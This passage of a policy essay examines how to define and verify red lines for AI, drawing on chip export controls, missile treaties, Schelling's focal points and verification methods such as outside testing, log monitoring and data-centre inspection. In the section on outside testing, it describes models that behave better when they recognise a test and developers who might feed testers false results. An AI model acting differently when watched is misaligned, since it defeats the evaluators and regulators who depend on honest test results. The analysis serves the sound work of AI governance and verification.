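In January 2026 the government loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to China with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. Officials had again set the limits to fit particular products, this time ones they were willing to let companies sell. AMD's MI325X falls under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, which has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, also qualifies.

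The bureau's stated reason was the security benefit of American leadership in AI. That is coherent as trade policy, because the United States had faster chips by then. But a red line would not have changed, because the H200 was as capable in January 2026 as it had been a month earlier.

Some of the rule's conditions are still worth copying. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a company can't design a new one to fit. An independent American laboratory must choose and test the samples. A company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it sells to American customers, so the rule limits the total quantity as well as the performance of each chip.

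### Wording that covered the defenders

A rule without a numerical limit can fail in the opposite way, by covering too much. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added controls related to "intrusion software" after reports that repressive governments were using European spyware against dissidents. They defined it as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes the device run someone else's instructions. The controls covered tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the know-how for developing it.

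Defenders use the same techniques. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone may write a small attack to prove that the flaw is real and send the details to the manufacturer, often in another country. Under the new wording, doing so could require a licence. When the American government proposed its version in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that it never finalised the proposal. Later that year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing legal complications. Italy gave a broad export licence to Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the controls, and revoked it only in 2016.

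In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted know-how shared for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the controls on tools for operating the software to cover only tools used for its command and control. The United States brought its own version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

The technical description applied to attackers and defenders alike, so the drafters had to add exceptions based on purpose. A capability limit on finding and exploiting unknown software flaws would need a similar exception so that defenders could use models such as Astra.

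### A limit on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration applied export controls to AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, the figure California later used in its safety law.

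The rule exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one firm in a restricted country, but not to publish them for the whole world. The bureau had reasons to exempt open models, including their value to researchers, but the exemption gave companies an incentive to publish, which was the riskier option.

It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, without officials having to revise it. But the definition could also have drifted, as with the IDAIS line on weapons.

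Nobody found out how developers would respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given companies 120 days to comply, until 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until November 2026, and that in the meantime companies could not be sure which other parts of the framework still applied.

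### What an exporter has to know

An end-use control applies even to products below every technical limit if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. American export law defines knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a "high probability" of that use. A court can infer this awareness from evidence that the exporter ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

Suppose a company founded last month orders 1,000 AI servers, gives a small flat as its address and declines the usual installation service. An exporter that ships the servers without asking questions may have knowledge in the legal sense, even if nobody told it where they were going. Knowledge is easier to prove than purpose, and using it as the standard means exporters gain less by avoiding the facts. The bureau publishes a list of such warning signs, called red flags, and added five in its October 2023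 rule.

The standard works less well when the facts change after the sale. The 2022 rule included an end-use control on Chinese supercomputers, which it defined partly by computing power within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. One commenter told the bureau that a buyer could start with a smaller machine and quietly upgrade it past the threshold with parts from someone else. The upgrade would make the exporter's signed statement about the intended use useless, even though it was true on the day of the sale.

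Chip factories have a similar problem, because they make chips to other companies' designs and may not know who the final customer is. In 2024 analysts found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The American government responded in January 2025 by presuming that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the factory can show otherwise, for example because the government has approved the designer. This puts the burden of proof on the factory, which has the best access to the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed one of the system's deadlines to 31 December 2026.

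### Renting what one cannot buy

For years a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country even though it could not buy them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A commenter pointed out the gap after the 2022 chip rule, and in October 2023 the bureau replied that it shared the concern. It issued the interim final rule on 19 November 2026, more than three years later.

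The new rule combines all three triggers. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips.

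Operators could avoid the limit by spreading chips over several buildings, so the bureau counts "linked" data centres together if they share work as a single system. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Doing so may be ordinary compliance, but it would also be a first step towards designing around the limit.

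### Smuggling and slow enforcement

Some buyers use smuggled chips instead of redesigned ones. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling.

The best-known current case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department started investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. In November 2026 Treasury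 Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the company, and President Trump suggested that officials may have hesitated because they wanted to protect relations with China.

Investigators need time to trace servers through several countries and prove a suspected violation. But politics may also have delayed enforcement, even though one government wrote the rule, investigated the case and controlled the licences. The November rule also added licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, so honest buyers there now face extra paperwork.

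Lists of forbidden buyers can also be evaded, because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies. Six weeks later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused that change until 9 November 2026, or later if the government prolongs the pause.

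### Choosing a number and revising it

A numerical limit stays effective longer if it measures something close to the harm. The 2022 export limits were based on the A100's specifications, so Nvidia could comply by making a slightly different version of the chip. Chip speed and training computation are better suited to deciding whom to inspect than what to forbid.

Where drafters have to use proxies, they should usually join them with "or", so that a product is exempt only if it falls below every limit. The 2022 rule used "and", which exempted the A800 because it fell below one. But adding measures makes a rule more complex. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that memory and connection speeds are too complicated and variable to be the main trigger for pausing AI training, and that counting operations is preferable. That is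 reasonable for training runs, but the H20 is a good reason not to rely on operations alone when the concern is how many copies of a model somebody can run.

Drafters should also give someone the power to revise the number quickly. Nvidia took one month to offer a chip that complied with the first limit, and the government took another eleven to tighten the rule, so China could legally buy a nearly equivalent chip for most of a year. The H20 remained available for even longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend regular expert reviews and point to the European Commission's power to update the AI Act's computation threshold without a new law.

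Even monthly revisions would leave gaps, so the numerical threshold needs to be backed by a rule based on purpose. For AI, this rule could forbid supplying a system or computing power below the threshold when the supplier knows, or deliberately avoids learning, that the recipient will use it for the prohibited act. It would supplement the threshold as the general purpose criterion supplements the chemical schedules. A second clause could treat a developer as over the limit if it lowered a system's measured score but left the dangerous ability substantially intact.

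The main objection to fast revision is that companies can't plan around it. In October 2023 the government published a rule that was due to take effect in November, then told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to several of its products, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the published limits and still lost billions of dollars when they changed. Companies that expect sudden changes have less reason to invest in careful compliance, and their foreign customers have a stronger incentive to switch suppliers.

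The bureau argued in 2023 that advance notice would have defeated the original rule's purpose, because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. This argument is persuasive for goods that buyers can store and for model weights, which a developer could publish just before a limit took effect, but less so for a rule about what companies may train next year.

A treaty could set different rules for tightening and loosening a limit. A technical body could tighten a limit immediately, as with schedules of AI models, but the change would lapse unless governments confirmed it. Loosening a limit would require a waiting period and published evidence that the danger had fallen. Companies would know in advance what evidence could lead to a change and when the next regular review was due.

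Getting many states to accept such a body would be difficult. The United States revises its chip limits quickly because it doesn't need anyone's agreement. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would submit the limits to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any member, including Russia, can block them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using access to chips as an incentive instead. An international agency would certify countries' AI regulation, and only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. This might work while very few companies make those chips, but it gives the least leverage over countries that can make their own.

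## Keeping a definition stable: missile treaties and later amendments

Governments can rarely revise a treaty as quickly as the United States revises its chip limits, so they have to work with a treaty's definitions for longer. Over that time, new technology can change what a definition covers, a government can reinterpret it, or the quantity it measures, such as a missile's range, can stop tracking the danger it was meant to indicate. Missile agreements offer examples of all three problems and of several attempts to fix them.

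### Drones under a rule for missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States and six other countries founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Under its strictest category, members should nearly always refuse to export a rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, whatever the buyer wants it for. Five hundred kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

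In 1987 an unmanned aircraft with that range and load was, in practice, a cruise missile. Engineers later developed large drones such as the Reaper, which carries cameras and weapons and returns to base. The Reaper exceeds both limits, so it falls under the same rule as a missile, although the regime exempts piloted aircraft that do similar work.

From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slower drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In July 2020 it announced on its own that it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to a less restricted category. In September 2025 it began to review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Neither policy changed the regime's text. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR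 Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the 2025 policy would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

The State Department argued that controls must keep pace with technology. That is reasonable for surveillance aircraft, but speed is a doubtful way to distinguish them from missiles. The Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities fly at under 200 kilometres per hour. Their payloads are below the 500-kilogram limit, but a larger drone could be used for the same kind of one-way attack.

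Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could help justify later exceptions for ballistic and cruise missiles. Something like this has started to happen. In early 2025 the outgoing Biden administration allowed more flexibility for exports of certain missiles and space rockets to some partners, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, however, calls the September change modest and argues that supplying chosen partners with better American missiles is part of the solution.

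China never joined the regime but agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. In October 2026 it revised its own list of drones that need an export licence. According to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls* (2026), the revision tightened controls on some riskier items and eased procedures for products now common in civilian life. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) gave the starting date as 18 November, 30 days after the announcement. Governments that update their own lists can move this fast, but their lists diverge, and buyers can look for the most lenient seller.

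### Rereading the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. They feared that if either country built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that are sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based.

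In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, soon nicknamed Star Wars, that came to include lasers in space. Whether the treaty allowed the United States to test them depended heavily on the word "currently".

On the traditional reading, the treaty's definition lists interceptors, launchers and radars only as the examples that existed in 1972. A laser that shoots down strategic missiles also counters them, so on this reading Article V bans testing one in space. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a "broad" reading, under which the definition covers only the three listed components. Its lawyers relied on Agreed Statement D, which accompanied the treaty. The statement, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* (1985), provides that if systems based on "other physical principles" appear in the future, specific limits on them "would be subject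 to discussion". The lawyers argued that there would be little to discuss if the treaty already banned these systems.

Statement D can be explained without the broad reading. The treaty allows each country a few ABM systems at fixed sites on land, and Statement D could concern only lasers at those sites, where the treaty might otherwise permit them. The ban on space weapons would then be unaffected. The broad reading also makes the word "currently" pointless. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty* reports that Senator Sam Nunn found no support for the broad reading in the negotiating record or the Senate's original debate. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded that the same negotiating record justified the change to the broad reading.

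The administration kept to the traditional reading in practice but still wanted the freer one. According to internal advice in the State Department's published records, the traditional reading was enough for the planned $26 billion research programme, but the freer reading might be useful later if the Soviets did not correct a radar that the Americans considered a clear violation.

Senators worried that a president could reinterpret any treaty this way. When they approved a new missile treaty in 1988, they attached a condition that the United States must interpret it as the president and Senate both understood it at the time. The White House opposed the demand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Opposes Senators’ Demand on Pact*. The condition limits how American presidents can interpret the treaty, but not how other countries can.

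An AI treaty that covered "advanced AI systems, currently consisting of large language models" would invite the same dispute. Its drafters should define a system by what it does and state that any systems the treaty lists are only examples.

### Four years to agree on a speed

The ABM Treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, but it banned giving those defences the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". It defined neither "strategic missile" nor that kind of test. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how longer-range regional missiles made this a problem. The shortest-range missile that the United States and the Soviet Union had both counted as strategic in 1972 could fly 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres,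 so a defence against it might count as a forbidden ABM system.

The United States proposed that a defence should count as an ABM system only after it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km/s. Russia wanted to cover any defence able to stop its missiles, tested or not, and suggested a limit of 3 km/s for both the target and the interceptor. That limit would have allowed the American army's main new interceptor, which flew at about 2.8 km/s, and ruled out two navy designs that flew at 4 km/s or more.

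The agreements the two countries signed in September 1997 used both numbers. Interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second were lawful if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The agreements did not settle the disputed cases, which were the faster interceptors. These were subject to the same test limits and could not be based in space, but each government would decide for itself whether they complied with the treaty.

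AI developers would probably prefer the American test, because a company could comply by never running an experiment that would demonstrate a dangerous ability. The Russian test would restrict systems based on what experts predict they could do. OpenAI's decision to act when it could not rule out a Critical ability in Astra is closer to the Russian test.

The 1997 agreements never took effect. Republican senators had complained in 1995 that the growing list of performance limits would extend the treaty to short-range defences. The Clinton administration promised to submit the agreements to the Senate as amendments but put this off, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

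In 1972, the Pentagon had used numbers more modestly, to decide which planned tests lawyers had to examine more closely. These were tests against a target faster than 2 kilometres per second or with an interception above 40 kilometres. Crossing either threshold was not in itself a violation, so an outdated number led to unnecessary paperwork rather than a diplomatic crisis.

### When range stopped tracking the danger

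The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Range and launcher type were good measures of the danger at the time because these missiles could reach European targets within minutes from trucks that were hard to find.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed countries to test sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land, so by his account each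 test could look lawful while the two together let Russia develop a banned missile.

Russia displayed the missile's launch container in January 2019, but observers could not tell from the container how much fuel the missile held. The United States left the treaty that August. In 2025 Ukraine said Russia had fired the missile at it, once from more than 1,200 kilometres away.

If the American and Ukrainian accounts are right, Russia cheated, and a better definition would not have stopped it. But the measure had also lost much of its value. In 2015 Russian warships in the Caspian Sea hit Syria with cruise missiles from about 1,500 kilometres away. The treaty did not restrict those missiles because they were launched from ships, although they would have endangered a European city as much as ground-launched missiles.

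The treaty's upper limit of 5,500 kilometres also caused trouble, because a new ballistic missile's range was measured by its longest test flight. Russia's RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres in a 2012 test and about 2,000 kilometres in later tests. The longer flight kept it outside the ban, even though it was well suited to European targets. For cruise missiles, the treaty instead counted how far they could fly before their fuel ran out. That closed this loophole, but it meant estimating an ability that inspectors had not seen.

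An AI developer could combine tests as the Americans say Russia did. It might measure a model's full hacking ability on an isolated computer, then connect a restricted version to the internet. Neither test alone would show what the unrestricted model could do online, but the developer could infer it from the two results. A capability limit should therefore let inspectors combine the results of separate tests.

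### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

All these disputes were about where to draw a line along a scale. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why such lines are fragile. In most negotiations, both sides would accept many outcomes rather than have no agreement. Each would give way if it expected the other to stand firm, so they tend to settle where both expect the other to stop. That point has to stand out from the points near it. For example, a negotiator who drops from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who drops to 49% looks likely to keep going.

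Schelling's best-known example is poison gas, which armies did not use in battle against each other in Europe in the Second World War. The enemies could settle on "no gas" with hardly any discussion, whereas allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the combatants could recognise a line between atomic and other weapons much more easily than a limit on the size of atomic bombs.

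By this reasoning, a training limit of 10^26 operations is hard to maintain. A company that wants 2 × 10^26 can ask why the smaller number is safe and the larger one isn't, and there is no obvious stopping point above either. A ban on any AI system in the chain that authorises a nuclear launch is easier to defend, because a government that accepts one system will find it hard to say why it should refuse the next.

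Schelling was writing mainly about tacit agreements, in which the parties can barely communicate and may get only one attempt. He thought the pull toward points that stand out is weaker when people can talk, and treaty negotiators can spend years choosing a number and writing down how to measure it. Schelling also accepted that precedent or a mediator's suggestion can make an otherwise arbitrary point stand out, and a signed treaty can presumably do the same.

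Several numerical limits did hold. The ABM Treaty and its 1974 protocol allowed each country one site with 100 interceptors, and neither built a larger system in the treaty's 30 years. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and both met that limit by the 2018 deadline. These treaties limited large objects that satellites or inspectors could find and count. A model's test score is much harder to verify that way.

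### What past arms control shows

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, tested similar ideas against past attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They found that complete bans with a clear focus, such as those on blinding lasers and exploding bullets, usually lasted longer than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. Early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing failed in wartime, when countries extended their attacks to forbidden targets.

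They also found exceptions. The Soviet-American treaties had complicated rules, but only two countries had to agree, and the rules applied in peacetime. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions sound absolute, but their definitions are complicated. The cluster munitions treaty, for instance, exempts weapons that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms and meets several other conditions. A simple prohibition may therefore still need numbers to define what it covers.

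This evidence supports Schelling only up to a point. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether countries want to control it. Governments may have kept the ban on blinding lasers because they had little use for the weapons, rather than because the rule was simple. Bombers were extremely useful, so even a total ban on them might have failed. There are too few cases to separate the effects of usefulness and simplicity very well.

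For weapons that do not exist yet, Scharre and Lamberth recommend describing what the weapon is intended to do, since drafters usually guess wrong about technical details. In 1899 governments banned *projectiles* that spread poison gas, but the wording did not cover the canisters from which Germany released gas in the First World War. An engineer can partly infer a weapon's intended purpose from its design, though less easily for a general-purpose AI model.

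They also warn that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for routine tasks such as scheduling repairs. A simple red line therefore has to name one application.

### Five ways to repair a definition

Even a good definition will need changes. Treaty drafters have five main tools, and each trades speed against consent and predictability.

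| Repair | Speed | Consent needed | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal amendment | Usually years | Each state that the change will bind, often including its legislature | High, because the text changes rarely and in public |
| Agreed interpretation | Weeks to years | The governments, often without their legislatures | Low if some states reject it or it stays secret |
| Technical annex with a simpler vote | Months to about two years | A large majority, without ratification | Good if the treaty limits what the annex can change |
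| Binding adjustment | Under a year after the vote | A large majority, which can bind the rest | Good on timing, but a state may have to accept a change it opposed |
| Scheduled review | On a fixed date | Whatever the treaty requires for the change itself | Good on timing, poor on the result |

Formal amendment is slow even when nobody objects. The two parties to the ABM Treaty signed a protocol in July 1974, and it took effect in May 1976. In a treaty with 190 parties, an amendment may also bind only the countries that ratify it, so two versions can be in force at once.

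*Agreed interpretation* avoids most of this delay. In 1978 the ABM Treaty's joint commission agreed on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant. That text is still classified, so the Congressional Research Service could describe it only in outline. A secret definition can work between two governments, but not for companies that have to obey the rule. Legislators may also see an interpretation as a disguised amendment, as many senators did in the 1990s. Still, an agreed interpretation is much more predictable than one party's rereading, or than letting a company rewrite its own thresholds, as OpenAI was doing in August 2026.

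Technical annexes let states update details without ratifying the treaty again, as they did when they added Novichok agents to the chemical schedules. Under some shipping treaties, a change to an annex takes effect on a set date unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties that own half the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Governments therefore can't delay a change by doing nothing.

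*Binding adjustments* come from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can speed up the cuts for any chemical that the treaty already controls. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change then binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

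In June 1990 the protocol's members adopted an adjustment to phase out the original chemicals by 2000 and an amendment to control new ones. The adjustment took effect in about eight months. The amendment took more than two years and applied only to states that had ratified it. The members have never needed the two-thirds vote, so it is unclear how a large country would react to being outvoted. The protocol also had advantages that an AI treaty may lack, including a small number of chemical manufacturers who were developing substitutes.

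Scheduled reviews make governments revisit a definition even when they would rather avoid the subject. But the ABM Treaty provided for a review every five years, and this did not prevent the 1985 dispute. Reviews work better with a source of new evidence, such as the expert panels that assess the Montreal Protocol at least every four years. Four years is far too long for AI tests, which can go out of date within months.

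A review can also decide whether to relax a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight sets of treaties and found that none states conditions for ending its restrictions altogether. For an international limit on training computation, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The plan gives governments time to learn, but a company that expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand rapidly.

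Governments that cannot fix a treaty may leave it. Finke would allow withdrawal at four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The short notice period protects members if a country outside the treaty suddenly catches up, but it also lets any member threaten to leave whenever it dislikes a proposed change.

### Which repair suits which red line

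A capability limit needs more than one amendment procedure because its parts go out of date at different speeds. The prohibition, such as a ban on models that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, should change only by formal amendment. The tests and pass marks belong in a technical annex that members can update within months. The Montreal Protocol suggests where to draw the line between the two procedures. Members could make a binding adjustment to the pass mark for a capability the treaty already covers, but would have to ratify the addition of a new capability. A state that accepted a limit on help with chemical weapons would then not be bound by a limit on persuasion it had never agreed to.

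A limit on training computation must be adjusted regularly, because better algorithms keep making computation a weaker proxy for capability. Finke notes that a limit on capabilities themselves might not need conditions for relaxing it, but that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that developers couldn't game.

New technology is less of a problem for a use ban, because a rule against using AI to make a chemical weapon applies to next year's models without any change. Reinterpretation is the greater risk, since governments and courts can disagree about what "use", "purpose" or "significant harm" means. Published, agreed interpretations suit a use ban best, and the treaty should bar any state from adopting a new one alone. Most legal systems do not allow courts to punish people for acts that were lawful at the time, so an interpretation that makes more conduct criminal should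 apply only to later acts. If an interpretation would go well beyond the treaty's original words, states should instead amend the treaty and change their own criminal law.

A setting limit usually lists places, users or types of access, and a technical annex can hold that list. If a treaty bans certain models from drones, for example, the annex could name the devices and connections that count as part of a drone. Members would need to update the annex often, or engineers could avoid the ban by moving the model to a data centre. A rule that requires human approval also needs scheduled review, because faster systems can leave the person too little time to decide.

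## Checking whether a line has been crossed

A stable definition is of little use if nobody can tell when someone has broken the rule. Governments will also hesitate to give up a useful system unless they can check that their rivals have done the same. The evidence they need and the burden of providing it depend on whether the red line names a capability, a use or a deployment setting.

| Red line | What proves a breach | Who holds the evidence | Does it exist before harm? | What the holder must reveal |
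|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Tests of the model | The developer | Yes, if someone tests | The model with its safeguards off |
| Use ban | A record of what someone did and often why | The user, plus the provider if the model runs on its servers | Sometimes, for attempts | Users' conversations |
| Limit on publishing weights | The published file and a test of it | Anyone who downloads it | Yes, but nobody can recall the file | Almost nothing |
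| Limit on internal use | Computing logs, research records and staff testimony | The developer | Yes | Research plans and data centres |
| Human approval of attacks | Weapon logs and operators' training | The armed forces | Rarely | Military software and tactics |

In most rows, the suspect holds the evidence. The rows that offer the earliest warning also tend to ask for the most valuable secrets.

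### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers can check a capability limit before release if the developer lets them in, but they rarely get much time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. METR said that more effort would probably have raised the model's scores, so a low score after three weeks is weak evidence that a model is within the limit.

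Giving testers only brief access is an even bigger problem for rules on behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks into someone else's computer once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers who give it 1,000 tasks have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will break into about 100 computers a day.

Some models also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and the model misbehaved somewhat more. More realistic tests help, but developers have to keep improving them as models get better at noticing that they are being tested.

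Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might itself identify testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them false results. Testers therefore need proof that they are examining the model customers use. One option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs an agreed test on encrypted material and releases only the result, so the developer's weights and the testers' questions stay secret. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

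Arms inspectors have had an easier job because they can measure physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although the INF Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument gives a comparable reading for a model, and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between experts.

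### Policing a use ban by its logs

For a use ban, the obvious evidence is the record of what people asked. Suppose a company searches a billion conversations for a forbidden use, and 10 in every million, or 10,000 in total, are violations. A detector that catches 99% of them finds 9,900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, that adds about a million false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations are violations.

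If the billion conversations take place in one day and a person needs two minutes to review each flag, the company needs about 4,200 full-time reviewers. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. They probably wouldn't be, because a pesticide chemist's questions are likely to trigger both. If the second detector also flagged 10% of the false alarms, 100,000 would remain.

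Ten violations per million may be realistic for fraud, but it is surely far too high for nerve agents. With only ten violations in the whole billion, the same detector would still raise a million false alarms. Checking accounts over several weeks should work better than judging single conversations, since a student may ask one alarming question while someone building a weapon needs answers to dozens. But a careful offender can spread the questions over several accounts or companies.

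Few governments would let foreign inspectors read their citizens' conversations with AI. Inspectors could instead send an AI company 1,000 disguised violations and count how many it reports. This would check whether the company was monitoring properly without exposing any customer, but it would not help with models that users download and run themselves.

### Declared computing centres

Training and internal use leave evidence in data centres. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

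- the developer really did the training or other work it declared
- that work followed the rules
- its known data centres did nothing else
- it has no hidden data centres

A cheat will choose whichever check is weakest, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. Power meters could then show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. If a site used enough electricity for 100 days of training and its owner declared 70, the owner would have to explain the other 30. Devices on the cables between chips could provide similar evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler option of recording data on the link between the data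 centre and the outside world.

Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. These three will probably remain open to cheating until researchers solve several hard problems. Governments would then need to make and install perhaps millions of devices. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

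*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive. Inspectors who visit periodically also can't see what happens between visits. The United States avoids this problem at nuclear power plants by keeping full-time inspectors on site, as it has since 1978. Video can save some travel, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests live tours in which an auditor tells the data centre's staff where to point the camera. Governments could try these tours first on exported chips, where a mistake would do less harm than under a treaty on dangerous models.

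### Hidden computing centres

Whether anyone can find a secret data centre depends mainly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually see. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip site resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

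The table below compares their findings with three proposed limits on training, and assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| Hidden chips | Chance of discovery | Time to reach 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Low | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless someone conceals the site | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | High, though a concealed site is possible | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

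Satellites can help to enforce a limit of 10^27 operations, but a limit of 10^24 would be very hard to enforce. This is a problem because the limit will have to fall as algorithms improve, which will make compliance harder to check.

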